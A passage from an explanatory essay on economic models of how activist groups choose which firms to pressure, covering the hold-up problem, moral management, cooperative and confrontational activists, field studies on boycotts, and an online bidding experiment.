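The same person can have a positive weight on one demand and a negative weight on another, even when both serve the same cause. According to CBS News' *PETA vs. McDonald's*, most American suppliers hung chickens upside down, fully conscious, and passed them through electrically charged water to stun them before slaughter. In its dispute with McDonald's, PETA argued that the birds could still feel pain and wanted suppliers to kill them with gas. A manager who cares a great deal about chickens but believes, rightly or wrongly, that gas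 is crueler might agree at once to audits of slaughterhouses, yet resist gas harder than a manager who thinks only about the price of chicken. PETA could predict very little about her response to either demand just from knowing that she is "ethical".

A manager with a strict rule against the demanded conduct will refuse however much harm the activist threatens, so her firm counts as recalcitrant for that demand. If activists learn that many principled managers hold such a rule, they should lower p for all principled managers. When μ is zero, lowering p from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the threatened harm from 0.5 to 0.17 and the demand from 1 to 0.67. A moral reputation can therefore make a firm an easier or a harder target, depending on what the activist thinks the manager's principles are.

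### The hold-up problem

A firm that expects a campaign might try to avoid it by improving first. In the original example, with μ at zero and p at 0.5, a campaign would leave the firm 0.5 worse off whether it conceded or not, so it would voluntarily improve by up to 0.5 units if that kept the activist away. The activist expects to gain only 0.25 from campaigning, so it would prefer any voluntary improvement above 0.25 units. Both sides would prefer an improvement of, say, 0.3 units to a campaign.

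The activist may campaign even if the firm improves voluntarily. Once the firm has improved by 0.3 units, the activist can treat the new level as current practice and demand another full unit. In this example the expected gain from a campaign is 0.25 wherever the firm starts, so the activist has as much reason to campaign as before. The firm foresees that it would lose 0.3 on the voluntary improvement and another 0.5 in the campaign, so it doesn't improve at all.

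Economists call this a hold-up problem. One party has to make an investment it can't take back, and the other can then use that investment to drive a harder bargain. For example, if a supplier builds a factory beside a customer's plant, the customer may demand lower prices once the factory is finished. Fear of this can prevent investments that would have benefited both.

McDonald's had a similar experience with PETA. According to PETA's *McCruelty*, the group suspended its protests indefinitely after the company agreed to some basic animal welfare measures. PETA then spent years privately urging McDonald's to require its American suppliers to switch to gas slaughter. Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, recount that PETA ended the nine-year truce in 2009 and launched a new campaign because it believed McDonald's had fallen behind Burger King and Wendy's. McDonald's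 always insisted that its changes in 2000, which included slaughterhouse audits, had nothing to do with PETA. If so, the company had improved voluntarily and then faced a new demand from its new baseline. If the changes were a concession, they stopped the protests only temporarily.

The case fits the model only loosely. PETA suspended its campaign indefinitely but did not promise to end it for good, and it later complained that McDonald's had achieved almost nothing since. Progress by the company's competitors had also changed what PETA could reasonably ask for. And nine years without a campaign may have been worth the cost of the original measures, even if McDonald's had known that the suspension would end.

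### Promising to stop

The hold-up problem disappears if the activist can commit not to campaign against a firm that has improved enough. In the example, any voluntary improvement between 0.25 and 0.5 units then leaves both sides at least as well off as a campaign would. Baron and Diermeier show that such a range exists if β/α is at most (2 − p)/(1 − p). At p = 0.5, harm can therefore cost the activist up to three times as much to deliver as rewards. Above this limit, the threat is too weak because the campaign would rely mostly on rewards, and the firm wouldn't give up enough to avoid it.

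A morally managed firm has to improve more than a profit maximizer to avoid a campaign. With μ = 0.2, the activist expects to gain 0.39 from a campaign against it, so the firm has to improve by at least that much, compared with 0.25 for the profit maximizer. The manager gets some satisfaction from the improvement, but her net loss from conceding is still 0.31, compared with 0.25 for the profit maximizer.

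An activist can't easily bind itself by contract not to campaign, but it can develop a reputation for leaving firms alone once they meet its demands. If it breaks its word to one firm, the next will expect the same and refuse to deal. Baron and Diermeier find that this gives an activist that expects to run many campaigns an incentive to keep its promises. The incentive is presumably weaker for a group that forms around a single issue and expects to disband, or for a loose movement in which nobody can stop other members from making new demands.

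The promise also has to be conditional. *Private Politics and Public Interest* points out that agreements without legal force hold only if something else enforces them, such as a credible threat to restart the campaign. After the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,000 people, over 70 companies, mostly European, joined a legally binding accord on building safety. American retailers mostly chose a voluntary agreement. An activist that gave up campaigning altogether would have no way to pressure a company that broke a voluntary agreement. The firm needs the activist to promise to stay away as long as the firm keeps to the agreed level, and not to raise that level later. The promise not to raise the level is harder to verify, because an activist can always describe a new demand as part of the old one.

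Whether the activist can commit to its original demand also affects whether a firm fights a campaign that has already begun. In one version of Baron and Diermeier's model, the target can spend money to fight back. The campaign succeeds with probability θh/(θh + f), where θ measures public support for the campaign and f is how hard the firm fights. If θ, h and f all equal 1, the chance of success is one half, and doubling public support raises it to two thirds. A responsive firm concedes immediately if the activist can commit to its original demand, but fights if the activist will use a victory to impose the harshest demand it can. A recalcitrant firm fights in either case.

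Firms sometimes improve even when activists can't promise to spare them in return. In *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism*, Baron (2016) assumes that activists can't make this promise and that a campaign's chance of success depends on both the firm's practices and its vulnerability. A firm that has improved enough is no longer worth a campaign, so it doesn't need the promise. The original example rules this out by assuming that the marginal value of improvement to the activist and its marginal cost to the firm are both constant. More vulnerable firms have to improve more to avoid a campaign, and some risk one instead, improving only enough to reduce its chance of success.

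In *Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics* (Baron 2014), the activist asks for less because this leads the firm to make more of these preventive improvements. Firms improve less in advance when campaigns are expensive to run, since a reluctant activist is easier to deter. Baron and Diermeier add that improving can benefit a firm even without a promise from the activist, because the activist may target a different firm instead.

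## Which firm a single activist targets

An activist group that can run only one campaign must choose which firm to target. In Baron's 2009 model of moral management, the choice is between a morally managed firm and a self-interested competitor. Because the firms do different amounts of CSR, customers who care about CSR may pay more for one firm's product than for the other's. A second activist would complicate the choice, because one group might cooperate with a firm that the other threatens.

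These customers are also citizens who can do good in other ways. Someone who worries about river pollution could pay extra for a cleaner detergent, donate to a charity that restores rivers, buy shares in the company that makes the detergent, or donate to an activist campaigning for cleaner factories. Baron assumes that some citizens value all of these, out of altruism or for the warm glow. The activist depends on their donations, so the harm it can threaten depends on how many of them prefer funding it to the alternatives.

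### Three linked markets

Baron models markets for products, shares and social pressure, and solves for all three together. In the product market, customers pay a premium for CSR. In the share market, investors who like owning a responsible company accept a lower return. Suppose ordinary investors want 10 percent a year, so a firm that earns $1 million a year is worth $10 million. If the firm spends $200,000 a year on CSR, its profit falls to $800,000. But if the investors who admire it accept 8 percent, it is still worth $10 million.

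In the market for social pressure, citizens pay an activist to change what firms do. If a group spends $200,000 on a campaign that makes a factory remove 100 tons of soot, its donors have paid $2,000 a ton. A donor who cares only about soot would do better to give to a charity that fits filters for $1,000 a ton, but one who enjoys taking on a polluter might still prefer the activist. The model's equilibrium therefore includes a price for activist-induced pressure as well as a price for CSR.

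The markets affect one another. A successful campaign raises one firm's CSR, which changes what customers will pay for both firms' products and what investors will pay for their shares. If firms do more CSR without pressure, citizens have less reason to fund the activist. In a 2006 version of the paper, Baron lets the target fight the campaign, though both sides have an incentive to settle.

### Why the principled firm is usually softer

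Baron predicts that if citizens do not distinguish between morally motivated CSR and CSR done under pressure, the activist is more likely to choose the morally managed firm, which is the softer target. Citizens might treat the two kinds of CSR alike because they can't tell them apart or because they don't care about the difference.

The firm is a softer target partly because the moral weight lowers the manager's net cost of conceding. Competition may also make it softer. The following illustration is not Baron's own derivation. Suppose a million customers each buy one product from one of two firms. The products are identical except for the firms' CSR, and the amount customers will pay per unit of CSR is spread evenly from $0 to $9. The morally managed firm does 2 units and its rival does none. When each firm sets its most profitable price, the morally managed firm charges $12 above its production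 cost and gets two thirds of the customers, while the rival charges $6 above cost and gets the rest. Before subtracting the cost of CSR, the morally managed firm earns $8 million and the rival earns $2 million.

Each firm's earnings are proportional to the gap between them, because firms compete less on price when their products differ more. If the morally managed firm adds a unit, the gap grows to 3 and its earnings rise to $12 million. If its self-interested rival adds a unit instead, the gap shrinks to 1 and the rival's earnings fall to $1 million. So if another unit costs either firm $6 million, conceding costs the morally managed firm a net $2 million and the rival $7 million. A manager with a moral weight of $1 million would concede to any threat above $1 million.

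If customers instead give no credit for CSR done under pressure, they still see a gap of 2 after either firm does the extra unit. Neither firm's earnings change, and the morally managed firm is the softer target only because of its manager's moral weight. Giving in might also make customers suspect that the morally managed firm had done some of its earlier CSR under pressure, a risk the self-interested firm doesn't face because it has no such reputation to lose. If customers stop crediting one of the morally managed firm's 2 earlier units, its earnings fall by $4 million.

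| How customers treat CSR | Threat needed, morally managed firm ($ million) | Threat needed, self-interested firm ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| They credit all of it | 1 | 7 |
| They credit only CSR done without pressure | 5 | 6 |
| The same, and giving in casts doubt on one earlier unit | 9 | 6 |

An activist that would target the principled firm if the public didn't care about motive might target that firm's rival if the public did. This depends on how much customers punish a firm for giving in to the activist, and they may not punish it at all.

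In the example, the morally managed firm's shareholders lose $2 million if their own firm concedes, but $4 million if the rival does, because the rival's product becomes more like their firm's. Shareholders who care only about money might therefore prefer that the activist target their own firm. This result depends on CSR being the only difference between the products. Firms that also compete on taste or location would lose less when a rival concedes.

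A morally managed firm may also be easier to hurt. In the example, its customers are the two thirds of the public who care most about CSR, and they are presumably the most likely to join a boycott. The self-interested firm's customers chose it because it was cheaper, so a campaign about its conduct would give few of them a reason to leave.

### Why stronger activists choose harder firms

Baron also predicts that higher-quality activists are better funded, target self-interested firms and obtain more CSR, while lower-quality activists target morally managed firms. If quality means being able to inflict more harm for the same money, one explanation is that self-interested firms, though harder to move, have more CSR left to concede.

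Suppose the morally managed firm has already made most of the improvements it can, and a threat of $1 million in harm would get one more unit of improvement from it. The self-interested firm has made none, and a threat of $9 million would get three units. A small group that can credibly threaten only $2 million has to target the morally managed firm. A group that can threaten $10 million could target either, and it gets three times as much from the self-interested one. Donors who notice this give more to the stronger group, which can then make larger threats.

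If both firms could improve by the same amount, even the strong group would choose the morally managed firm, because that firm would concede to a smaller threat. The prediction therefore makes most sense when morally managed firms have little left to improve.

It also qualifies the claim that activists target morally motivated firms. Such a firm should expect demands mostly from groups that can't do it much damage, while more powerful groups target its competitors.

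### When "soft" means vulnerable

In the 2016 article *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism*, Baron uses "soft" to mean vulnerable to a campaign, whatever the manager's morals. For example, a drinks company with a famous brand and managers who care only about profit can be soft, while a maker of industrial valves whose owner has strong principles can be hard.

Baron's market here has many firms that differ in vulnerability, many donors, and activists whose number depends on how much the donors give. A firm must choose its practices before it knows whether an activist will target it.

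An invented example shows why soft firms have to improve more than hard ones to forestall a campaign. Let s measure a firm's practices, from 0 (nothing beyond the law) to 1 (everything an activist could want). A campaign succeeds with probability v(1 − s), where v is the firm's vulnerability, and success raises s to 1. The activist values a complete overhaul at $1 million and a partial one in proportion, and a campaign costs it $80,000. Its expected gain, in millions of dollars, is v(1 − s)², so it campaigns only if this exceeds 0.08. The table also includes a radical activist, which values a complete overhaul at $4 million.

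| Vulnerability (v) | Practices that forestall a moderate activist | Practices that forestall a radical activist |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The softest firm has to do three times as much CSR as the next softest to keep a moderate activist away. A campaign against it is four times as likely to succeed, so it has to leave the activist much less to gain. The firm with a vulnerability of 0.08 can ignore moderate activists and maximize its profit, but it can't ignore the radical one. Baron likewise finds that radical activists may threaten harder firms than moderates do and cost more to forestall, but that some firms are too hard for any campaign.

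Forestalling a campaign isn't always worth the cost. Suppose practices at level s cost a firm $10 million times s², losing to a campaign would cost it another $10 million, and there is an even chance that a moderate activist will single it out. A firm with a vulnerability of 0.125 can forestall a campaign for $0.4 million. It does so because it would expect to lose about $0.6 million by taking the risk. The most vulnerable firm would have to spend $3.6 million to forestall. It does better to raise s only to 0.125, which slightly lowers the campaign's chance of success and brings its expected total cost to about $2.3 million. If an activist singles it out, a campaign follows.

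If the softest firm were certain that an activist would target it, taking the risk would cost it about $4.4 million, so it would pay the $3.6 million and no campaign would take place. This is why Baron finds that a higher probability of an activist targeting a given firm leads to fewer campaigns. A year with few campaigns might mean that activists are weak, or that they are so strong that firms have already improved.

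An activist group with the staff for one campaign can influence dozens of firms, because each has to prepare before it knows which one the group will target. But each firm is less likely to be targeted when there are more of them, since the group can't target them all. Baron concludes that activists and their donors have an incentive to threaten as many firms as possible.

An activist can threaten more firms by going through their suppliers or customers. Baron describes such campaigns as an innovation for reaching firms that were too expensive to target or had little to fear from a direct campaign. PETA similarly pressed McDonald's and KFC over how their suppliers slaughtered chickens, since few diners knew who the suppliers were. *Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition* (Abito, Diermeier and Besanko, 2019) finds a similar rationale for targeting a consumer-facing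 company that cares a lot about its reputation instead of the companies in its supply chain that cause the harm. When the potential targets are in different industries, the activist in the model tends to choose the firm with the weaker reputation or the one more sensitive to damage to its reputation.

A firm can be "soft" in one sense and hard in the other. A morally managed valve maker is soft in the 2009 sense but hard in the 2016 sense, and the reverse is true of an unprincipled drinks company. So although several studies report evidence that activists choose soft targets, that evidence doesn't establish that they choose moral ones.

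### What the field studies measure

Baron, Harjoto and Jo (2011) tested the three-market theory on a panel of more than 1,600 firms from 1996 to 2004. Their data came from Kinder, Lydenberg, Domini (KLD), a company that rated firms' environmental, social and governance practices, and they used the "strengths" in KLD's ratings to measure CSR. Pressure may raise CSR, and CSR may attract pressure, so a correlation between them can't show which causes which. To separate these effects, they estimated three equations together, for financial performance, CSR and social pressure. This works only if some influences on each of the three have no direct effect on the others, which is hard to be sure of.

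They found that firms with more CSR came under more pressure, as did firms with weaker financial performance, and read both results as consistent with activists choosing soft targets. Stanford GSB's *Social Pressures Affect Corporate Strategy and Performance* (2009), which describes an earlier version of the study with 2,010 companies, gives the example of Starbucks, whose reputation for social responsibility attracted protesters who wanted it to sell fair trade coffee. It adds that the effect of pressure came almost entirely from activists and other private groups rather than from government.

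In both an earlier working paper and the published version, firms with more CSR and weaker finances face more pressure. Some other results changed, including the link between CSR and financial performance. Financial performance rose with CSR in the working paper, but the two are uncorrelated in the published version.

But KLD's ratings measure conduct, and activist pressure can improve conduct. Nike became an industry leader on factory conditions after activists prominently targeted it in the 1990s, so it could score well without being morally managed in Baron's sense. If activists then target Nike again, the data will show pressure on a firm with high CSR, even though its managers' morals may not have contributed to that CSR.

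The 2011 paper comes closest to addressing motive when it compares industries. Among firms that sell to consumers, CSR rises with financial performance, which fits managers who spend on CSR when they can afford it. Among firms that sell to other businesses, CSR falls as financial performance rises, and Baron, Harjoto and Jo consider this consistent with moral management. These firms have no consumers to reward them directly, so a manager's convictions are a natural explanation for their CSR. But corporate customers can insist on good conduct from their suppliers, in which case the motive would be commercial.

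#### Boycotts and reputation

*Good Firms, Good Targets* (King and McDonnell, 2015) tests whether a good image shields a firm from boycotts (a "halo") or exposes it to them (a "liability"). Firms with better reputations, and firms that had announced more good works in the previous six months, were more likely to face a boycott. King and McDonnell suggest that a virtuous image makes any lapse more noticeable, and that activists target respected firms to get attention for their cause.

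For example, the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, boycotted Heinz's StarKist tuna because the brand's fishing methods killed dolphins. According to *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013), the group's executive director did not claim that the boycott would noticeably reduce Heinz's revenue. Heinz was a good target because it wanted people to see it as health-conscious and caring. A company can want this image for purely commercial reasons, so the campaign could work even if nobody at Heinz cared about dolphins.

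The reputation measure in this research provides little information about morals either. McDonnell and King use *Fortune* magazine's ranking of the most admired companies, which is based on a survey of executives and industry analysts. The legal scholar Sharon Gilad, reviewing the targeting study for Jotwell, points out that such a reputation mainly reflects profitability and commercial success. This makes the result harder to reconcile with the KLD study, in which firms with stronger financial performance faced less pressure. Perhaps successful companies attract the boycotts that make the news, while weaker ones attract more pressure of other kinds.

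Relying on newspaper coverage can also bias the evidence on which firms activists target. McDonnell and King's sample comes from boycotts that six national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. It includes 195 boycotts with 237 targets, of which 221 had usable data. They acknowledge that newspapers pay more attention to campaigns against high-profile organizations. If reporters ignore boycotts of obscure firms, a sample like this will overstate activists' interest in famous ones.

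The link between announcements and boycotts could also run partly in the other direction. McDonnell and King mention that a firm that hears a boycott is coming may start publicizing its good works before the formal announcement. Firms do publicize them more afterward. Targets issued an average of 3.37 press releases about good works in the six months after a boycott began, up from 2.42 in the six months before, while the number fell slightly at similar firms that were not boycotted. The targets' releases dealt with other good works and never mentioned the boycott. This resembles the partial adoption of stakeholders' demands that *Heterogeneous Stakeholder Pressure* (2026) takes as a starting point.

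Past boycotts also strongly predicted new ones. So a firm that activists target repeatedly may announce more good works in response to one boycott, then face another for unrelated reasons, such as its size. The announcements would then predict the second boycott even though they did not attract it.

Even so, firms' responses to boycotts support one part of the theory. After a boycott, firms in the top third of *Fortune*'s ranking issued press releases about good works at a 30 percent higher rate than firms in the middle third, with other differences held constant. This fits Abito and colleagues' suggestion that activists look for firms that are sensitive about their reputations, but it fits much less well with their suggestion that activists choose firms with weaker reputations.

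Gilad found the results on CSR troubling because they imply that activists press responsible firms to become more responsible but put little pressure on irresponsible firms to improve. She allows for a more reassuring explanation, that firms' announcements are a poor guide to their conduct and activists aren't misled by them. The boycott data can't show whether this explanation is right, since they record what firms said about themselves.

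Responsible firms also attract activist hedge funds, which buy shares in a company and challenge its strategy or board. A manager who gives in to Greenpeace may therefore have to defend the expense to such a fund. Herbst-Bayliss (2020), in *Companies that spend on social causes risk hedge fund challenge*, reports a study in which an American company had about a 3 percent chance of becoming a target, and the biggest spenders on CSR had nearly twice that chance.

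#### Past responses and personal values

An activist could also choose a firm by how it has treated earlier activists. McDonnell, Soule and King (2017), in *Taking Aim*, argue that activists are drawn both to firms that have given in before and to firms that have always refused. The first kind will probably give in again without much effort from the activist, while the second is easy to cast as a villain, which provokes outrage and helps a group recruit supporters. On this view, neutral firms are the least likely to be targeted. They examined the idea using fifteen years of data on activists' dealings with 300 large firms.

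Baron's activist targets a self-interested firm when the activist is strong enough to obtain more from that firm. A group looking for a villain might target the same firm with little hope of winning, because the fight brings in members and money. The two explanations make different predictions about concessions, since a villain might refuse to concede year after year and remain a useful target.

A firm's record of conceding is close to what the formal models call responsiveness, but it doesn't show motive, because the firm may have conceded either because its managers agreed with the demand or because its sales were falling. Most studies of targeting have this limitation, since researchers need measures they can observe across hundreds of firms. Lenox and Eesley (2009), in *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets*, used a simple model of a campaign to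 derive hypotheses about observable features of firms, then tested them on a dataset of environmental campaigns. Acharya, Gras and Krause (2022), in *Socially oriented shareholder activism targets*, used eight years of data on social performance and shareholder proposals at 992 American firms.

Briscoe, Chin and Hambrick (2014), in *CEO Ideology as an Element of the Corporate Opportunity Structure*, come closer to addressing motive. They argue that the personal values of a firm's leaders make it more or less attractive to activists, and they use the chief executive's political ideology, liberal or conservative, as a signal of those values. The activists they study are employees deciding whether to press their own company. Employees may know their chief executive's views better than outsiders do, and they have more to lose if they misjudge them. Ideology is also only a rough guide to moral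 weight. A conservative chief executive might care a great deal about a typically liberal cause, and a liberal one might care about it but not enough to give up any profit.

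## Confrontation for one firm, cooperation for the other

Companies often face moderate and radical activists at once. The office-supply chain Staples stopped buying paper from Asia Pulp and Paper, which critics accused of deforestation in Indonesia, and resumed after the supplier pledged to preserve forests. Staples agreed to work with Greenpeace on monitoring the pledge. Meanwhile, the Rainforest Action Network protested at Staples stores and urged customers to write to the chief executive. In *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, Baron and colleagues argue that these protests made Greenpeace a more appealing partner and so strengthened its position with Staples. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect, in which the presence of a radical group lets a moderate one get more from a firm than it otherwise could.

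A second activist can also change which firm faces a campaign. A lone activist tends to target the morally managed firm, because it concedes more easily. When a cooperative activist is also present, the profit-maximizing firm becomes the more likely target.

### The cooperative activist gets first pick

In *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics*, Baron models a socially responsible firm and a profit maximizer that face two activists. The confrontational activist threatens a campaign, while the cooperative one offers expertise or legitimacy. Working with the cooperative activist can also shield a firm from the campaign, so the firms compete for its attention, and they compete harder when the threat is greater.

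If the firms would reject the confrontational activist's demand, the cooperative activist chooses to work with the socially responsible firm, and the confrontational activist campaigns against the profit maximizer. If the threat is strong enough that the firms would accept the demand, the cooperative activist is indifferent between the two firms.

A simplified example, which is not Baron's own, suggests why. Suppose each unit of improvement costs either firm $1 million in profit. The responsible firm's manager values each unit at $0.2 million on moral grounds, so her net cost is $0.8 million per unit. The confrontational activist will demand 4 units from whichever firm the cooperative activist does not work with, and will threaten a boycott that would cost that firm $2 million. Either firm would refuse the demand, because 4 units have a net cost of $4 million to the profit maximizer and $3.2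 million to the responsible manager, both more than the cost of the boycott. To avoid the boycott, the profit maximizer would offer the cooperative activist up to 2 units, and the responsible manager would offer up to 2.5. The cooperative activist therefore works with the responsible firm, and the profit maximizer is boycotted.

Now suppose the boycott would cost $5 million. Either firm would rather make the 4 units of improvement than face the boycott, so a firm that fails to win the cooperative activist's protection will make them. Neither firm will offer more than 4 units to avoid making 4, and competition pushes both offers up to that level. The responsible manager still finds each unit cheaper, but this applies equally to units she offers the cooperative activist and units she concedes to the confrontational one, so her morals no longer give her a reason to outbid her rival.

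No campaign takes place in the second case, because the firm accepts the demand. Baron therefore predicts that when campaigns occur, they are between confrontational activists and profit-maximizing firms, while responsible firms work with cooperative activists. A responsible firm may still have to improve more than a boycotted one. In the example with the $2 million boycott, the responsible firm has to offer at least 2 units to win, while the boycotted firm may not improve at all.

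### Why a lone activist chooses differently

If the confrontational activist were the only activist in the example and could adjust its demand to suit its target, it would target the responsible firm. With a $2 million boycott, it could get 2.5 units from that firm and only 2 from the profit maximizer. The lone activist in Baron's 2009 model also tends to target the responsible firm.

The cooperative activist wants the responsible firm as its partner for the same reason. In the 2012 model, the cooperative activist chooses first and protects its partner, so the confrontational activist is left with the profit maximizer. In both models, the responsible firm is softer, but the models differ in which activist deals with it.

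The confrontational activist changes target only if it respects the partnership, and many activists don't. Walmart began working with the Environmental Defense Fund in 2005. Baron and colleagues think this may have led some environmental groups to back off, but union-backed activists kept up their campaign over the company's labor practices. In 2004, while PETA was observing its truce with McDonald's, the Animal Rights Militia attacked two of the chain's restaurants in California. A responsible firm whose partner can't restrain other groups may still be their most attractive target.

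A single activist group can also offer firms protection from its own disruption. *Radical Activism and Self-regulation* (Chiroleu-Assouline and Lambert-Mogiliansky, 2022) models a group that uses non-violent civil disobedience, such as blockades, against polluting firms but can disrupt only some of them. The group knows how much each firm pollutes, but not how much a disruption would cost that firm. Its best plan is to make the firms compete to be left alone, by guaranteeing not to disrupt a firm that concedes enough. The most vulnerable firms concede the most for this guarantee, so the group disrupts the least vulnerable and most polluting firms. Firms that can cut pollution cheaply are also readier to concede. A moral weight makes conceding less of a loss too, so a morally managed firm would presumably tend to concede enough to avoid disruption, although the model contains no such firms.

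Some of the most vulnerable firms risk a campaign in Baron's 2016 model of the market for activism, where activists can't guarantee them protection. A soft firm's risk of a campaign seems to depend less on the number of activists than on whether it can buy reliable protection from one of them.

| Model | Activists | What citizens can tell apart | Likely target of a campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral management (2009) | One | The prediction assumes they don't distinguish moral CSR from CSR under pressure | The morally managed firm |
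| Confrontation and cooperation (2012) | One of each kind | Not a condition of the prediction | The profit maximizer |
| Market for activism (2016) | Many, with no power to promise restraint | Firms have no reputations yet | Vulnerable firms, whatever their morals |
| Civil disobedience (2022) | One, which can promise restraint | How much each firm pollutes, but not how vulnerable it is | The least vulnerable and most polluting firms |

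### Bidding for protection

In the 2012 model, the cooperative activist has no reason to prefer either firm when both would give in to a threat. Baron and colleagues extend the model to the case where the activist prefers one anyway.

The two firms in the example, Adcom and Tracker, have developed ways to identify people's computers for advertisers. Tracker's mission statement mentions only profit, while Adcom's also mentions privacy, and Adcom already has a basic privacy policy. A cooperative activist, PrivacyPlus, will give one firm its seal of approval, which is worth r in extra revenue. A confrontational activist, Stryker, then campaigns against the other firm, which gives in by adopting privacy protections that cost it as much as the threatened harm, h.

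The firms bid simultaneously for PrivacyPlus's protection. A bid is the amount of advertising revenue a firm would give up for privacy if PrivacyPlus selected it. If PrivacyPlus takes the higher bid, each firm bids r + h. With a seal worth $20 and a threat of $30, both bid $50. The selected firm gives up $50 and gets $20 back, so it loses $30. The cooperative activist threatens nobody, but its partner loses as much as the firm targeted by Stryker, the confrontational activist.

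Favoritism changes this. Suppose PrivacyPlus treats Adcom's bid as if it were b dollars higher than it is. The firms don't know b, but they know it is equally likely to be anywhere between a low value L and a high value H. (A negative b means that PrivacyPlus favors Tracker.) A firm that raises its bid by a dollar is more likely to win, but pays a dollar more if it does. When each firm balances these against the other's best bid, and H is at least twice L, the bids are

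Adcom's bid = r + (2/3)h_A + (1/3)h_T − (2H − L)/3

Tracker's bid = r + (2/3)h_T + (1/3)h_A − (H − 2L)/3

where h_A and h_T are the harms that Stryker threatens against Adcom and Tracker. Each firm's bid rises with the threat to its rival as well as the threat to itself, because a rival in more danger bids higher.

Suppose b lies between −2 and 8, so PrivacyPlus favors Adcom by $3 on average. With a $20 seal and a $30 threat to both firms, Adcom bids $44 and Tracker bids $46. Adcom still wins 60 percent of the time. Adcom expects to lose $26.40, and Tracker expects to lose $28.40. Each would lose $30 without favoritism. They lose less here because uncertainty about what PrivacyPlus wants weakens the competition between them.

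The general formula for the difference in expected profit is

Adcom's profit − Tracker's profit = (h_T − h_A)/3 + (2/3) × average favoritism

Tracker also outbids Adcom by this amount. In the example, the threats are equal and the average favoritism is $3, so both differences are $2.

Baron and colleagues also state this result as a formal proposition, which seems to contain a misprint. As printed, Adcom comes out ahead only if h_T − h_A is at least twice the average favoritism. That condition would be harder to meet the more PrivacyPlus favored Adcom, and it would put Adcom behind in the example. The formula implies that Adcom comes out ahead when h_T − h_A is greater than minus twice the average favoritism, so the proposition is probably missing a minus sign.

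Stryker may also favor one firm. If it reduces its threat against Adcom from $30 to $24 and still threatens Tracker with $30, Adcom cuts its bid to $40 and Tracker cuts its bid to $44. Adcom now wins only 40 percent of the time, so the smaller threat makes it more likely to be Stryker's target. But Adcom's expected loss falls to $22.40, because the campaign it faces is milder. Tracker's expected loss falls to $26.40, because it no longer has to bid as much to win.

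### The experiment

Baron and colleagues then had people play these roles online to find out whether activists have favorites and how strong that favoritism is. They recruited players through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and got 837 usable responses in five panels. Four panels covered the two activists and the two firms. In the fifth, players took Stryker's role but could spend a different amount against each firm. Most people earned $1.00 to $1.50 for 6 to 12 minutes of play.

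Each firm could earn $100 with no privacy protections, and Adcom's existing policy had reduced its earnings to $90. PrivacyPlus's seal was worth $20. Stryker had $10 to spend, enough to do $30 of harm. PrivacyPlus could contribute another $10, raising the harm to $45, or $20, raising it to $52.

The $10 cost of Adcom's policy was sunk, so nothing the firm did in the game could recover it. From then on, Adcom's players earned money the same way Tracker's did, by losing as little profit as possible. The experiment therefore measures how activists treat a firm that looks responsible, but it is weak evidence of how a manager with moral preferences would bargain.

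#### Which firm the cooperative activists chose

PrivacyPlus's players chose between two firms whose randomly generated bids were equal on average, but 69 percent chose Adcom. Players were more likely to choose a firm if its bid was higher. They were also more likely to choose Adcom if they felt confident of getting a strong privacy policy from the firm they selected. Baron and colleagues suggest that Adcom may have seemed soft, and so more willing to agree to strong protections.

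Players might also have been giving Adcom credit for the privacy it already provided. If so, the model predicts that Tracker would outbid Adcom by more than $6, but the gap was about $2. However, players received only a dollar for every $67 of payoffs in the game, so accepting a bid from Adcom that was $3 lower cost them less than 5 cents. An activist group that had to give up real improvements might be less willing to accept a lower bid.

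#### What the firms bid

Without favoritism or uncertainty, both firms would bid $50, $65 and $72 at the three levels of harm. The average bids were $8 to $14 lower, and Adcom's were lower than Tracker's, as the model predicts for the favored firm. Bids also rose with the threat, but this is weaker evidence because each player saw the three threats in ascending order, and Baron and colleagues dropped anyone who lowered a bid when the threat increased, reasoning that they had probably misunderstood the game.

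Another possible explanation for the low bids is caution. A firm that bids too little can lose no more than the harm from Stryker's campaign, while one that bids too much can lose a lot more. As Baron and colleagues point out, caution doesn't explain why Adcom's players bid less than Tracker's.

A manager who really valued privacy would have a reason to bid more. Suppose she values each dollar's worth of privacy protection at 20 cents. At the lowest threat, losing the contest would mean $30 of protections, at a net cost to her of $24. She would therefore bid up to $55 for PrivacyPlus's seal, compared with $50 for a profit maximizer. Because looking responsible allows a firm to bid less, a firm that both looks responsible and has such a manager could bid either more or less than its rival.

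#### How hard the confrontational activists campaigned

When players could set a separate budget for each campaign, they spent an average of about $12 against Adcom and $21 against Tracker. Of 183 players, 29 spent nothing against Adcom and only 3 spent nothing against Tracker. This leniency reduced their own earnings, because Stryker's payoff, the harm it did minus its spending, was $20 for a $10 campaign, $25 for a $20 campaign and $22 for a $30 campaign, regardless of the target.

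The players who could set separate budgets treated Tracker about as harshly as those who had to treat both firms alike, but they treated Adcom less harshly.

#### Playing the game out

The players did not interact online, so Baron and colleagues simulated each version of the game 120,000 times, each time drawing one player at random for each role and combining their choices. When both firms faced the same threat, PrivacyPlus selected Adcom 67 to 70 percent of the time, even though Adcom bid $48 to $50 on average and Tracker bid $51 to $52.

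After counting the $20 it gained from the seal, the selected firm lost around $30 on average, while Stryker's campaign cost the other firm more than $40. In the simplest version of the model, the two losses are equal. Winning the contest was worth more than the theory predicts because the players bid cautiously, and Adcom usually won.

When Stryker could choose a different campaign for each firm, the average harm was $30 to $36 for Adcom and $43 to $44 for Tracker. Adcom's players responded to the milder threat by bidding $39 to $45, while Tracker's players bid $52 to $53. PrivacyPlus then selected Adcom only 51 to 63 percent of the time, so the predicted match between profit maximizers and confrontational activists became much weaker. In the version where PrivacyPlus selected Adcom 51 percent of the time, Stryker's campaigns hit Adcom almost as often as Tracker.

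Baron and colleagues conclude that self-regulation could be an effective way for a firm to protect itself. But it may not pay for itself. Adcom's policy cost $10, while its lead over Tracker, calculated from the formula, is only about $2 when the threats are equal. The lead rises to between $8 and $13 when Stryker can make a milder threat against Adcom. These larger figures are less reliable because nobody told the players that the other firm might face a different threat, so they couldn't adjust their bids as the model assumes.

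### Who pays for the threat

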